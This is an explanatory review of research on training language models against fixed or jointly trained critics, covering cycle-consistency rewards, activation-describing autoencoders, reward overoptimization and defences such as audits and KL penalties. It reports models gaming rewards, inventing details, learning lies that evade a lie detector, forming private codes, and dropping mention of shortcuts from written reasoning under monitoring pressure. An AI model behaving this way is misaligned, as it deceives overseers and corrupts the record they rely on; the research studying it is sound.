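Suppose a generator always writes "left" when the fluid is on the right. A frozen reconstructor draws the fluid on the left, so the reward falls. A reconstructor trained jointly with the generator can learn that "left" means right and draw the fluid on the correct side, which gives a perfect reward even though every one of these reports is wrong. In the same way, a return generator can learn to undo a swap of 3s and 8s.

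A frozen reconstructor can't learn new terms, so a correct term that it didn't learn in training doesn't raise the text's score. Neither does anything beyond its input limit. The reconstructor also fills gaps with typical details. If it draws every banana yellow, a caption for a yellow banana can omit the colour without lowering its score. A caption that correctly says "green" may score no higher if the reconstructor ignores the word.

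Joint training removes these restrictions, and it is the only option when no suitable reconstructor exists beforehand. But the words then no longer need to have their ordinary meaning. Neither a pre-existing reconstructor nor a jointly trained one penalizes a false statement if the reconstruction would be the same without it.

### From captions back to images

Bahng, Chan and colleagues used a frozen reconstructor to judge image captions in *Cycle Consistency as Reward* (2025). They had 11 captioning models describe about 7,600 detailed photographs, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 to make an image from each caption. They compared each generated image with the original photograph using DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Of two captions for the same photograph, they counted the one whose image was more similar to the original as better.

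Running the cycle from image to text and back produced 398,000 caption comparisons. In the other direction, four image generators made images from a text, a captioning model described the images, and a sentence-similarity model compared the descriptions with the original text. This added 468,000 comparisons, for a total of 866,000, all without human labels.

Drawing a picture for every caption is slow, so Bahng and colleagues trained a reward model, CycleReward, to predict the winners. It takes an image x and a caption and outputs a score r. For a preferred and a rejected caption, the loss is

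loss = −ln σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the same function as in DPO. If the preferred caption's score is higher by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13.

The table shows how often each method ranked two candidates in the same order as the benchmark. DetailCaps-4870 tests detailed captions, and GenAI-Bench tests whether generated images match their prompts.

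| Method | DetailCaps-4870 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rebuild score | 56.46% | 52.52% |
| CycleReward, trained on caption pairs | 58.02% | 53.49% |
| CycleReward, trained on image pairs | 51.74% | 55.20% |
| CycleReward, trained on both | 60.50% | 55.52% |
| HPSv2, trained on human preferences | 54.34% | 56.13% |
| VQAScore, a model with 11 billion parameters | 50.24% | 64.13% |

CycleReward is best on captions by a clear margin, although it has only 477 million parameters. On generated images it is far behind VQAScore. The "correct" order for captions comes from the average rating of three commercial AI models, so CycleReward's lead partly reflects agreement with those models. But on RLHF-V, a collection of human preferences, the reward model agreed with people in 66.5% of caption comparisons, compared with 58.6% for the raw score.

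### How the reward model beat its own labels

The reward model can be more accurate than the raw rebuild score, even though all its training labels came from that score. Each label depends on a single random drawing, so a good caption can lose because its drawing turned out badly. The reward model isn't given the drawings, so it can't learn which ones were unlucky, only what kind of caption tends to win. If the better caption wins 70% of the time, a model that has learned this tendency will pick it every time, and so will be right more often than its labels were.

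When Bahng and colleagues averaged the raw score over several drawings per caption, accuracy improved up to about five drawings and then levelled off, still below the reward model. Random variation between drawings therefore explains only some of the errors, and the rest must be systematic. In one example, a text describes a red bird, and Stable Diffusion 3 correctly draws one. But the drawing is a typical close-up, and its composition is closer to a photo of a blue bird than to the photo of the red one, so the raw score matches the text to the blue bird. CycleReward compares the text with each photo directly and scores the red one higher.

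The reward model started from BLIP, which had already learned to relate images to text, so it could also draw on that knowledge. This knowledge was not enough by itself, since the version trained only on image pairs ranked captions less accurately than the raw score.

Learning from rankings was essential. When Bahng and colleagues trained the model to predict the exact similarity instead, its accuracy on captions fell to 41.87%. They suggest that comparisons capture relative preferences better. A probable reason is that the exact score depends heavily on the photo. A vague caption for a picture of one apple may produce a closer drawing than an excellent caption for a crowded market. Comparing only captions of the same photo removes the differences between photos.

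Bahng and colleagues also used the caption pairs to train Qwen-VL-Chat directly with DPO. Its score on DeCapBench, which measures the accuracy and completeness of captions, rose from 26.47 to 30.63. Training on a somewhat larger set of preferences from GPT-4V raised it to only 28.03, but reduced hallucination more. On a separate hallucination test, the model scored 2.99 before training, 3.11 after training on the cycle-based pairs, and 3.32 after training on the GPT-4V preferences.

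An additional correct detail usually improves the rebuilt image, so CycleReward tends to score longer captions higher. The captions it ranked best out of 250 for a photo were more complete than VQAScore's choices but somewhat less accurate. Stable Diffusion 3 accepts at most 77 tokens, and DreamSim often gives the foreground more weight than the background, so a mistake late in a long caption or about the background may lower the score only slightly.

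*CapRL* (2025) uses a looser check than regenerating the image. A language model that cannot see the image has to answer questions about it from the caption alone. To answer a question about a frisbee's colour, for example, the model needs a caption that mentions it. The check is limited to what the questions cover, but it doesn't depend on whether an image generator can draw the scene.

### From mathematics to Lean and back

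Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check proofs. Someone must first translate the theorem from English into Lean, and a translation can be valid code yet express a different theorem. In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, a Stanford course project, Shebzukhov (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter generator to do this translation.

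Shebzukhov trained two models on matched pairs, a generator that translates English into Lean and a second model that translates Lean into English, and then froze the second. For each theorem, the generator wrote eight Lean versions, and the frozen model translated them back. The reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original sentence and the back-translated one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, and the cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction. Shebzukhov trained the generator on this reward with GRPO and a KL penalty.

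| Generator | Similarity on FineLeanCorpus (700 theorems) | Similarity on PutnamBench (660 theorems) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, matched pairs only | 0.513 | 0.422 |
| 2 billion parameters, then the rebuild reward | 0.669 | 0.561 |
| 9 billion parameters, matched pairs only | 0.585 | 0.548 |

With these gains, the small generator outperforms one more than four times its size. Its error in predicting FineLeanCorpus's own Lean statements rose only slightly, from 0.680 to 0.691, so it could still predict normal Lean almost as well as before. The gain of 0.139 on PutnamBench is more trustworthy than the gain of 0.156 on FineLeanCorpus, because PutnamBench contains university competition problems from outside the training corpus.

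But the main result is measured with the same similarity score that served as the reward, using the same frozen translator. Shebzukhov found cases where the generated "Lean" closely resembled English and the translator repeated the original sentence, which earned a perfect reward. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or how many of the generated statements compile, so the size of the real improvement is unknown. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the training curve. It starts at an average reward of 0.82, but the same starting model scored 0.513 on held-out theorems from the same corpus.

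### Would the reward notice a changed quantifier?

A translator into Lean can easily get the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" wrong, which can make a true statement false. "For every natural number there is a larger one" is true, but "There is a natural number larger than every natural number" is false.

The reward can catch the mistake only if the frozen translator renders the wrong order faithfully, instead of producing the more familiar true sentence, and the two English sentences have noticeably different embeddings. Shebzukhov did not test this, but the embeddings probably differ only slightly because the sentences share their topic and nearly all their words. GRPO can amplify a small difference if the eight candidates are otherwise alike, but they usually are not. A correct candidate translated back in unusual wording could easily score lower than a wrong one translated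 back in the original wording.

Bahng and colleagues ran a related test on images. Winoground consists of 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, and each caption has its own picture. The raw rebuild score chose the right caption for both pictures in 29.0% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The parallel is loose because that score compares images instead of sentences, but the result shows that a general similarity measure may respond very little to the relations between words.

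Shebzukhov recommends adding Lean's compiler to the reward and replacing the embeddings with a stronger test of equivalence. The compiler would reject malformed code. It would accept swapped quantifiers, because both statements are valid Lean and a placeholder stands in for the proof, so only an equivalence test would address that error.

### Describing a model's activations in words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the rebuild check to a source that nobody can read directly. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The Anthropic researchers wanted English descriptions of what activations represent, but had no correct descriptions to train on.

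A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both adapted from the frozen model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. The two train together, the reconstructor by ordinary gradient training to reduce its error and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with the negative of that error as its reward.

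The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained. With h for the activation and R(t) for its reconstruction from the text t,

score = 1 − average of ‖h − R(t)‖² / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

Always predicting the mean activation gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from predicting the mean.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries, with instructions to imagine what a model reading the text would be thinking about. This training gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raises it to between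 0.6 and 0.8, while a KL penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style.

### Whether the descriptions became more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tests with known answers to find out whether a better score meant better descriptions. In each test, another model had to answer from the description alone, for example by classifying the text that the original model had been reading. Performance improved on all five tests during joint training for three Claude models, but some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on the classification test rose from 83% to 86%, so most of that accuracy came from the initial training on summaries.

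The descriptions also helped in an audit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test in which an AI agent has to discover the hidden motivation of a model that researchers trained to misbehave. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data that caused the behaviour succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA.

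In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. In roughly half the attempts, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for it, so the description was connected to something that influences what the model writes.

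Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such results don't establish that a description is true. A text can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does, as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents. For example, NLA descriptions mention being tested more often when the model is being tested, and less often when researchers make the test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond the same way as one representing the belief "I am being tested".

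Claims about the text the model has just read are easier to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of these claims were false, and the share stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used for judging individual claims.

### The effect of the starting descriptions

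*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) discusses a July 2026 study of how much an NLA depends on the summaries it starts from. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements about the text. They used the open model Qwen2.5-7B and Anthropic's released training code. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new passages into separate claims and judged whether each was true of the passage. The researchers call a true claim "plausible".

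| Starting summaries | Final reconstruction score | Plausible claims before joint training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, although one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other. Joint training made the normal NLA less truthful and the other only slightly more truthful. A high reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true.

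Joint training did remove wording that was merely useless. When the researchers had Claude add praise of ancient Carthage to every summary, mentions of Carthage fell to 0.6% of descriptions within the first 200 of 780 training steps. The praise took up limited space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the source can help the reconstructor, so training does not penalize it.

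The study covers only one small, fairly old model, with a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. The false summaries were also partly true, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word may account for much of the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with the last word, scored 0.67.

Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 does much better. About 64% of its claims about themes are true, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Its reconstruction score is 0.61, lower than the Qwen version's. Different judges produced the two sets of figures, so only the large difference between them means much.

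A reader asked what would happen if the verbalizer started by copying the end of the passage instead of describing it. In a quick follow-up, the researchers trained a verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens. It quoted badly, and its reconstruction score before joint training was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new normal run. After joint training, both scored 0.67. The text from the verbalizer that started by quoting now read like a loose imitation of the passage, often with the right theme but the wrong details, so very different texts can evidently satisfy the same objective.

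### Useful and unsupported at the same time

Lek and colleagues repeated the standard training on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. As in the July study, reliability declined as reconstruction improved. The share of claims that the passage contradicted or did not support rose, and so did the number of writing faults. In Anthropic's released NLAs for open models, this share was between 76% and 93%. The figure for Qwen, 92.6%, fits with the July study's 7.6% of true claims. The flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for Claude may therefore not hold for smaller models.

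But the descriptions also became more informative. Lek and colleagues took pairs of similar passages, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and had another model use a description to answer a question whose answer differs between the two. At the start of joint training, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right description as with the other passage's. Within a few hundred updates, it was three to eleven times as probable. A description can evidently convey the difference between the passages, such as who lent the book, and still include invented details, such as the book's title.

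Part of the problem is that the reward can give the verbalizer no credit for a true statement. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The true description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the description.

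Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the reconstructor can infer from "east or west" that the original direction is east, so the statement now earns a reward.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
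|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions stayed about as useful for classification and contained fewer unsupported claims, so the form of the reward matters. Most claims were still unsupported because the new reward, like the old one, measures only how well the text helps to recover the activation. A single AI judge checked the claims against the passage, so it could also count a correct statement about what the model expected to come next as unsupported.

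### Private codes

Joint training could produce a code that only the two models share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, and the gap between the original and altered descriptions didn't grow during training, so a code based on exact wording or punctuation is unlikely. Similar experiments that added noise to CycleGAN's maps had the opposite result.

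Successful reconstruction from a paraphrase or translation does not rule out a code made of false statements. For example, if a verbalizer writes "the meeting is on Tuesday" whenever the hero of a story carries a lamp, a paraphrase or French translation will still mention Tuesday, and the reconstructor can still infer the lamp.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in a small artificial setting. The passages came from templates with slots for facts, so the truth of every claim was known. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five standard runs, the jointly trained pair came to depend on false wording.

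In the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reconstructor, Dingeto then replaced the jointly trained one with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. The reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of the coded claims with the jointly trained reconstructor, but on only 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims mattered as much as before, so the independent reconstructor lacked the code rather than simply being worse at its task. The result was nearly the same when it had learned from differently phrased templates.

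Dingeto found a different weakness in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction was good, but changing a specific claim measurably affected it for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. Paraphrasing did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking the content words destroyed it, so the score seems to depend on the general gist. A description can get a name or a date wrong and still score almost as well.

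An independent reconstructor helps expose codes after training, but Dingeto did not train a verbalizer against one. An adversary can also exploit a fixed reconstruction score. When one edited descriptions to contain a lie and still score well, it avoided about 87% of the penalty the lie would otherwise have incurred.

Dingeto's own remedy checks the activation directly, without going through text. Small classifiers added during the training of the model under study help keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. A probe, which is a separate, simple classifier fitted afterwards, can then compare a description's claims with the activation. On a model with 160 million parameters, the probe rated a random true claim above a random false one about 95% of the time, even after the adversary's edits. For a model without this training, the figure was 51%, no better than guessing. Like a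 label classifier, the method covers only facts chosen in advance.

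## How a generator games a frozen classifier

Dingeto's adversary deliberately tried to exploit a fixed score. Ordinary training can lead a generator to do the same without being designed to, because it moves the generator towards whatever scores highest, and text that exploits the critic's mistakes can score as high as good text.

### Why training finds the mistakes

A frozen classifier learned from ordinary text, so its accuracy figures only measure how well it does on similar text. Suppose the word "refund" appears almost only in complaints in human-written reviews. A classifier that counts the word as negative is then nearly always right, and a test on human reviews reveals no problem. But a generator can put "refund" into any sentence. If that raises the score, training makes the word more common, and the classifier's rule fails on more and more of the generated texts.

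Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the same problem with length. If longer answers were always better in the critic's training data, the critic may go on preferring length past the point where it helps. They separate this from plain noise in the scores. When quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution,

real share of a gain in score = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

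If the noise in the critic's score has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of any gain in the score is real. This noise makes progress slower than it looks but never turns it into a decline. For quality to fall, the critic usually has to make systematic errors on texts unlike its training data.

Training can find mistakes in the classifier that nobody knows about. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same search process that produced AlphaGo's Move 37, which broke with the conventions of human Go players, also finds loopholes in a reward.

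Selection alone is enough to show the effect. Suppose that 1% of a generator's samples exploit a flaw in the critic, that these exploits are worthless, and that they always outscore sound texts. The sound texts vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the critic ranks them perfectly. If the critic picks the best of n samples,

chance that an exploit wins = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

average quality of the winner = 0.99ⁿ × n / (n + 1)

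| Samples | Chance that an exploit wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.01 |

Quality peaks at nine or ten samples and then falls, while the critic's score keeps rising. The critic would still rank 98% of random pairs correctly, so it would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test. Reinforcement learning can worsen the problem because every exploit that earns a high reward becomes more likely in the next batch, which raises the share of exploits above 1%.

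The example depends on where the critic's mistakes lie. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares critics that are wrong about different parts of the quality range. When a critic misjudges the texts it scores highest, results can look acceptable while the generator stays close to its starting point, then collapse as it moves away. A critic that ranks the best texts accurately guides training well, even if it ranks the worst ones in reverse order. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that, for a critic with a given error, picking the best of n texts leads to a similar decline in results when n is large.

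### Four kinds of high-scoring failure

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent measurements of what generators learn from a frozen critic in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained generators of 1 to 2 billion parameters against frozen reward models built on the Qwen and Llama model families. They used two much larger reward models as a proxy for true quality. The unearned gain is the part of the increase in the critic's score that was not matched by the larger models' scores.

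Some of the unearned gain came from giveaway features, the equivalent of "refund". Wang and colleagues wrote rules that each remove one such feature from a response and leave the rest word for word, then scored the result again. For a Qwen generator trained against the Qwen critic, removing formatting such as headings and lists eliminated 35% of the unearned gain. Under the Llama critic, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of external resources accounted for about 5%. The giveaway features therefore depend on the critic. Formatting contributed nothing to the Qwen generator's unearned gain early in training, so the generator learned to use it later.

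A generator can also leave out anything that might lower its score. The Llama critic gave higher scores to responses that displayed diligence, and generators trained against it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. On 300 simple factual questions, the Qwen generator's rate of non-answers rose from 10% to 67%, and the Llama generator's from 21% to 98%. The Llama generator answered 35% of the questions correctly before training and 2% afterwards. Summaries that drop details and X-ray reports that shrink to half their length are the same kind of failure.

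Other texts get the right label even though no person would write them. One example is the string of repeated medical words that got a high RadGraph score. CycleGAN's hidden signals are the equivalent in images. Soft words and straight-through estimates may make such texts easier to find, because the gradient points toward whatever the classifier responds to.

Finally, the critic and the generator may share an error from the start, so the generator doesn't need training to find it. Wang and colleagues repeated the factual questions with the user suggesting a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the suggestion raised the share of answers adopting the error by 57 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for Llama. The critics scored these answers about the same as others, while the larger models scored them much lower. Training left the rate of adopting the error roughly unchanged, because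 doing so earned no extra reward.

The Qwen critic scored made-up details higher than admissions of uncertainty. Before training against this critic, the generators invented details in 83% and 95% of cases when asked about studies, towns and companies that do not exist. Training raised these rates to 97% and 100%. An existing fault survives training if the generator and critic share a blind spot for it, but it gets worse if they share a preference for it.

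Wang and colleagues found no sign that training against a critic from the generator's own family produced a larger unearned share. Same-family critics did score texts from their own family's generators 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than other critics did, relative to true quality, but this bonus was there from the start. All the critics learned from the same preference data, so the result doesn't cover a generator and critic that share training data of their own.

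### How quality rises and falls

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the critic's score lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this effect. To avoid paying for a huge number of human judgments, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised generators against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

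They measured how far the generator had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting quality counts as zero, quality follows

best of n samples: quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

α describes the early gain and β how strongly the critic's errors reduce it. Both depend on the critic. For the best of n samples, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, quality peaks at d = 1.67, or about 43 samples, and the gain falls to zero at roughly 180,000 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

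Larger critics had a smaller β, and critics trained on more comparisons also let the generator reach higher quality. The generator's size mattered surprisingly little. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same distance and with almost the same gap between the two scores, though two sizes are too few to establish a pattern. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for a model that can deliberately manipulate its critic.

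*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall with DPO and fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to win rates judged by GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues' results from October 2026 are less dramatic. They express the damage as

unearned share = 1 − (rise in true quality / rise in critic's score)

with both rises in standard deviations. In one run, the unearned share was 7% after 50 steps and 39% after 600. True quality stopped improving at about step 370 but then stayed level, so almost everything the generator gained afterwards was unearned. The final share was 41% or 43% for the Qwen generators and 61% or 66% for the Llama generators, which started out weaker and had less real improvement within reach.

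The difference from the earlier results probably comes from the KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues used throughout and Gao and colleagues left out of their main experiments. When Wang's group cut the penalty to a fifth of its usual strength, quality fell after its peak, but only by 0.067 standard deviations. Training stopped at 600 steps, so the plateau might not have lasted.

Better critics also reduced the unearned share. When a critic picked the best of 64 responses, the share averaged 42% for critics trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

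All these critics score the overall quality of a response. None of these studies measured the curve for a simple label classifier, whose score leaves out most of what makes a text good. Its curve might well turn down earlier, because more of the ways to raise its score are unrelated to quality.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a frozen lie detector, a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations and estimates whether an answer is deceptive. The generator had an especially strong incentive to exploit this classifier's mistakes.

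One dataset contains about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question and two prepared answers, one true and one contradicting the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. They imagined labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector catches it, and valued an undetected lie at 2, a true answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. These values set the odds of each preference, so the labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. By the paper's formula, they should prefer a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time, but the paper gives about 5%.

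The detector's only role in training was to label the preference pairs. DPO trained the generator directly on those pairs. For GRPO, a reward model first learned the preferences from the pairs, then scored the generator's new answers. This reward model was the frozen critic, and it could learn the detector's blind spots from the labels. GPT-4o judged how many of the final answers were lies.

With GRPO, the share of final answers that were lies depended sharply on how many lies the detector caught during labelling. It was 8% with a detector that caught 95% of lies and 93% with one that caught 57%. The jump came at a detection rate of about 70% to 75%, and below that the generators lied in more than 85% of their answers. But with DPO, the rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed under 25% for realistic detectors.

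Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. In GRPO, the generator writes several answers to each question and learns which ones get the highest reward, so it can discover what kind of lie goes undetected. In DPO, it trains on one prepared pair of answers per question and learns little about why a particular lie succeeded. Consistent with this explanation, GRPO generally led to more lying when the reward model had learned the exact reward values and so represented the labelling rule better.

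The strength of the KL penalty also mattered when the detector was mediocre. With a detection rate of about 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers, while a strong one reduced lying towards zero. With the weakest penalty, the answers also became degenerate and all followed one template. With a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty's strength made much less difference.

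Most of the evasive answers scored just low enough to pass the detector's threshold, but many still scored far higher than true answers did. A stricter threshold would have caught these but also caused more false alarms.

The experiment deliberately rewarded a successful lie twice as much as the truth, so its 85% figure can't be used to predict results for a sentiment classifier or a disease labeller. It also used a single dataset and models that had already been trained to be honest. The more general finding is that there is a sharp threshold in how many failures the critic can miss. A generator trained against a critic that misses 10% of failures can be well behaved, but one trained against a critic that misses 40% fails almost all the time.

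### Training pressure on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google published an estimate of what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Developers read this text for signs that the model is cheating. The estimate is from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

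Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by words associated with them, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects a rise in the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

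A frozen label classifier reads the finished text, which is what developers want to improve. If the classifier calls a supposedly negative review positive, the right response is to rewrite the review. In Google's run, the reasoning was only evidence of how the model had solved the task, so the model could relieve the pressure either by avoiding the shortcut or by leaving out the evidence. Leaving it out also damaged the record that people would have used to discover the problem, whereas people can still see the bad reviews when a generator games a sentiment classifier.

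The two cases are more alike when a label stands for a fact outside the text. For instance, a classifier that penalises reports for mentioning a misplaced tube would train the generator to stop mentioning it, even though the tube is still misplaced.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

Against unnatural text and other rare exploits, the usual remedy is the KL penalty. If training maximises reward − β × KL, the best possible generator follows

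new probability of a text ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose again that 1% of the original texts are exploits, and that exploits get a reward of 1.0 while all sound texts get 0.8. With β = 0.1, exploits make up 7% of the output after training. With β = 0.04 they make up 60%, and with β = 0.02 more than 99%. An exploit that began as one in a million texts would stay below 1% even with β = 0.04. The penalty protects well against texts the original generator almost never wrote, but poorly against faults it already had.

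*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same contrast in a model small enough to compute exactly. Output quality starts at 0.31. With a critic that overrates rare bad outputs, stronger optimisation first raises quality to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. Optimisation that adjusts only a single setting ends at 0.60 with this critic. But with a critic that overrates an output the generator already produces often, even this restricted optimisation can end at 0.04, far below the starting quality.

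A simpler method, early stopping, ends training before the generator has moved too far. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked as well as a KL penalty. Quality depended on how far the generator had moved, and the penalty only made it stop moving sooner. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings, and in the lie-detector study the penalty played a larger role.

Developers can't use the critic's score to decide when to stop training, because the score keeps rising after quality has peaked. They need another measure of quality, even if they check it only every few hundred steps.

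### Several critics and occasional audits

A second critic is the natural defence against giveaway features, because a word that fools one classifier may not fool another. Suppose two critics each have a flaw that 1% of texts exploit, the flaws are unrelated, and the reward is the lower of the two scores. A text must then exploit both flaws to get an undeservedly high reward, and only one in 10,000 does. The chance that 100 samples include such a text is about 1%, compared with 63% for one critic. If both critics have the same flaw, the chance stays at 63%.

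Critics often share flaws. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that critics built from the same pretrained model make correlated errors. In their own experiment, the two critics came from different model families, yet rewarding the lower of their scores made the results worse. Responses grew to 728 tokens, probably because both critics overrated long responses. The agreement rule that Ye and colleagues used for summaries gave better results, but it combined two metrics that work on different principles.

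Wang and colleagues also tried audits, in which the larger reward models occasionally replaced the critic. An audited response received the larger models' score, minus a penalty if the critic had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. Other language models then compared the trained generator's responses with those it had given before reinforcement learning.

| Safeguard added to the KL penalty | Trained generator's response preferred |
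|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two critics | 61.4% |
| Audits of 2% of responses, large fines | 67.2% |
| Audits of 5% of responses, no fines | 68.0% |
| Audits of 20% of responses, small fines | 71.4% |
| Audits of responses on which two critics disagree | 73.1% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, even though the 2% and 20% audits had the same average fine. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, since a rare, enormous fine dominates the update in which it occurs. The length penalty removed the long responses, but it left the generator free to exploit something other than length and made it worse overall. Corrections for length had also failed to prevent over-optimisation in the 2024 DPO experiments.

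Human reading is the most direct remedy for omissions and invented details, because a person can notice what is missing and check claims against the source. In Roit and colleagues' summaries, human raters found names and job titles that the entailment classifier had let through. People can't read every output, but the audit results suggest that a moderate number of checks, spread thinly over training, may help. The auditors in that experiment were reward models, so applying the result to human readers is an extrapolation.

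People also make mistakes that training can exploit. Gao and colleagues describe a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A fluent X-ray report with an invented finding may similarly fool a reader who hasn't seen the X-ray.

### Retraining the critic

Retraining can correct the critic's mistakes, which the remedies so far leave in place. Developers collect texts from the current generator, have people label them, and train the critic on these and the old data. The critic then learns that a review can contain "refund" and still be positive. It can stay frozen until the next round of retraining.

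Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds together cover the distance d, retraining adds

extra quality = β × d × ln k

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from eight to 16. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 study of repeated retraining also found that it reduced over-optimisation, with diminishing gains. In the imitation experiment, too, the discriminator that kept training kept working longer than the frozen one.

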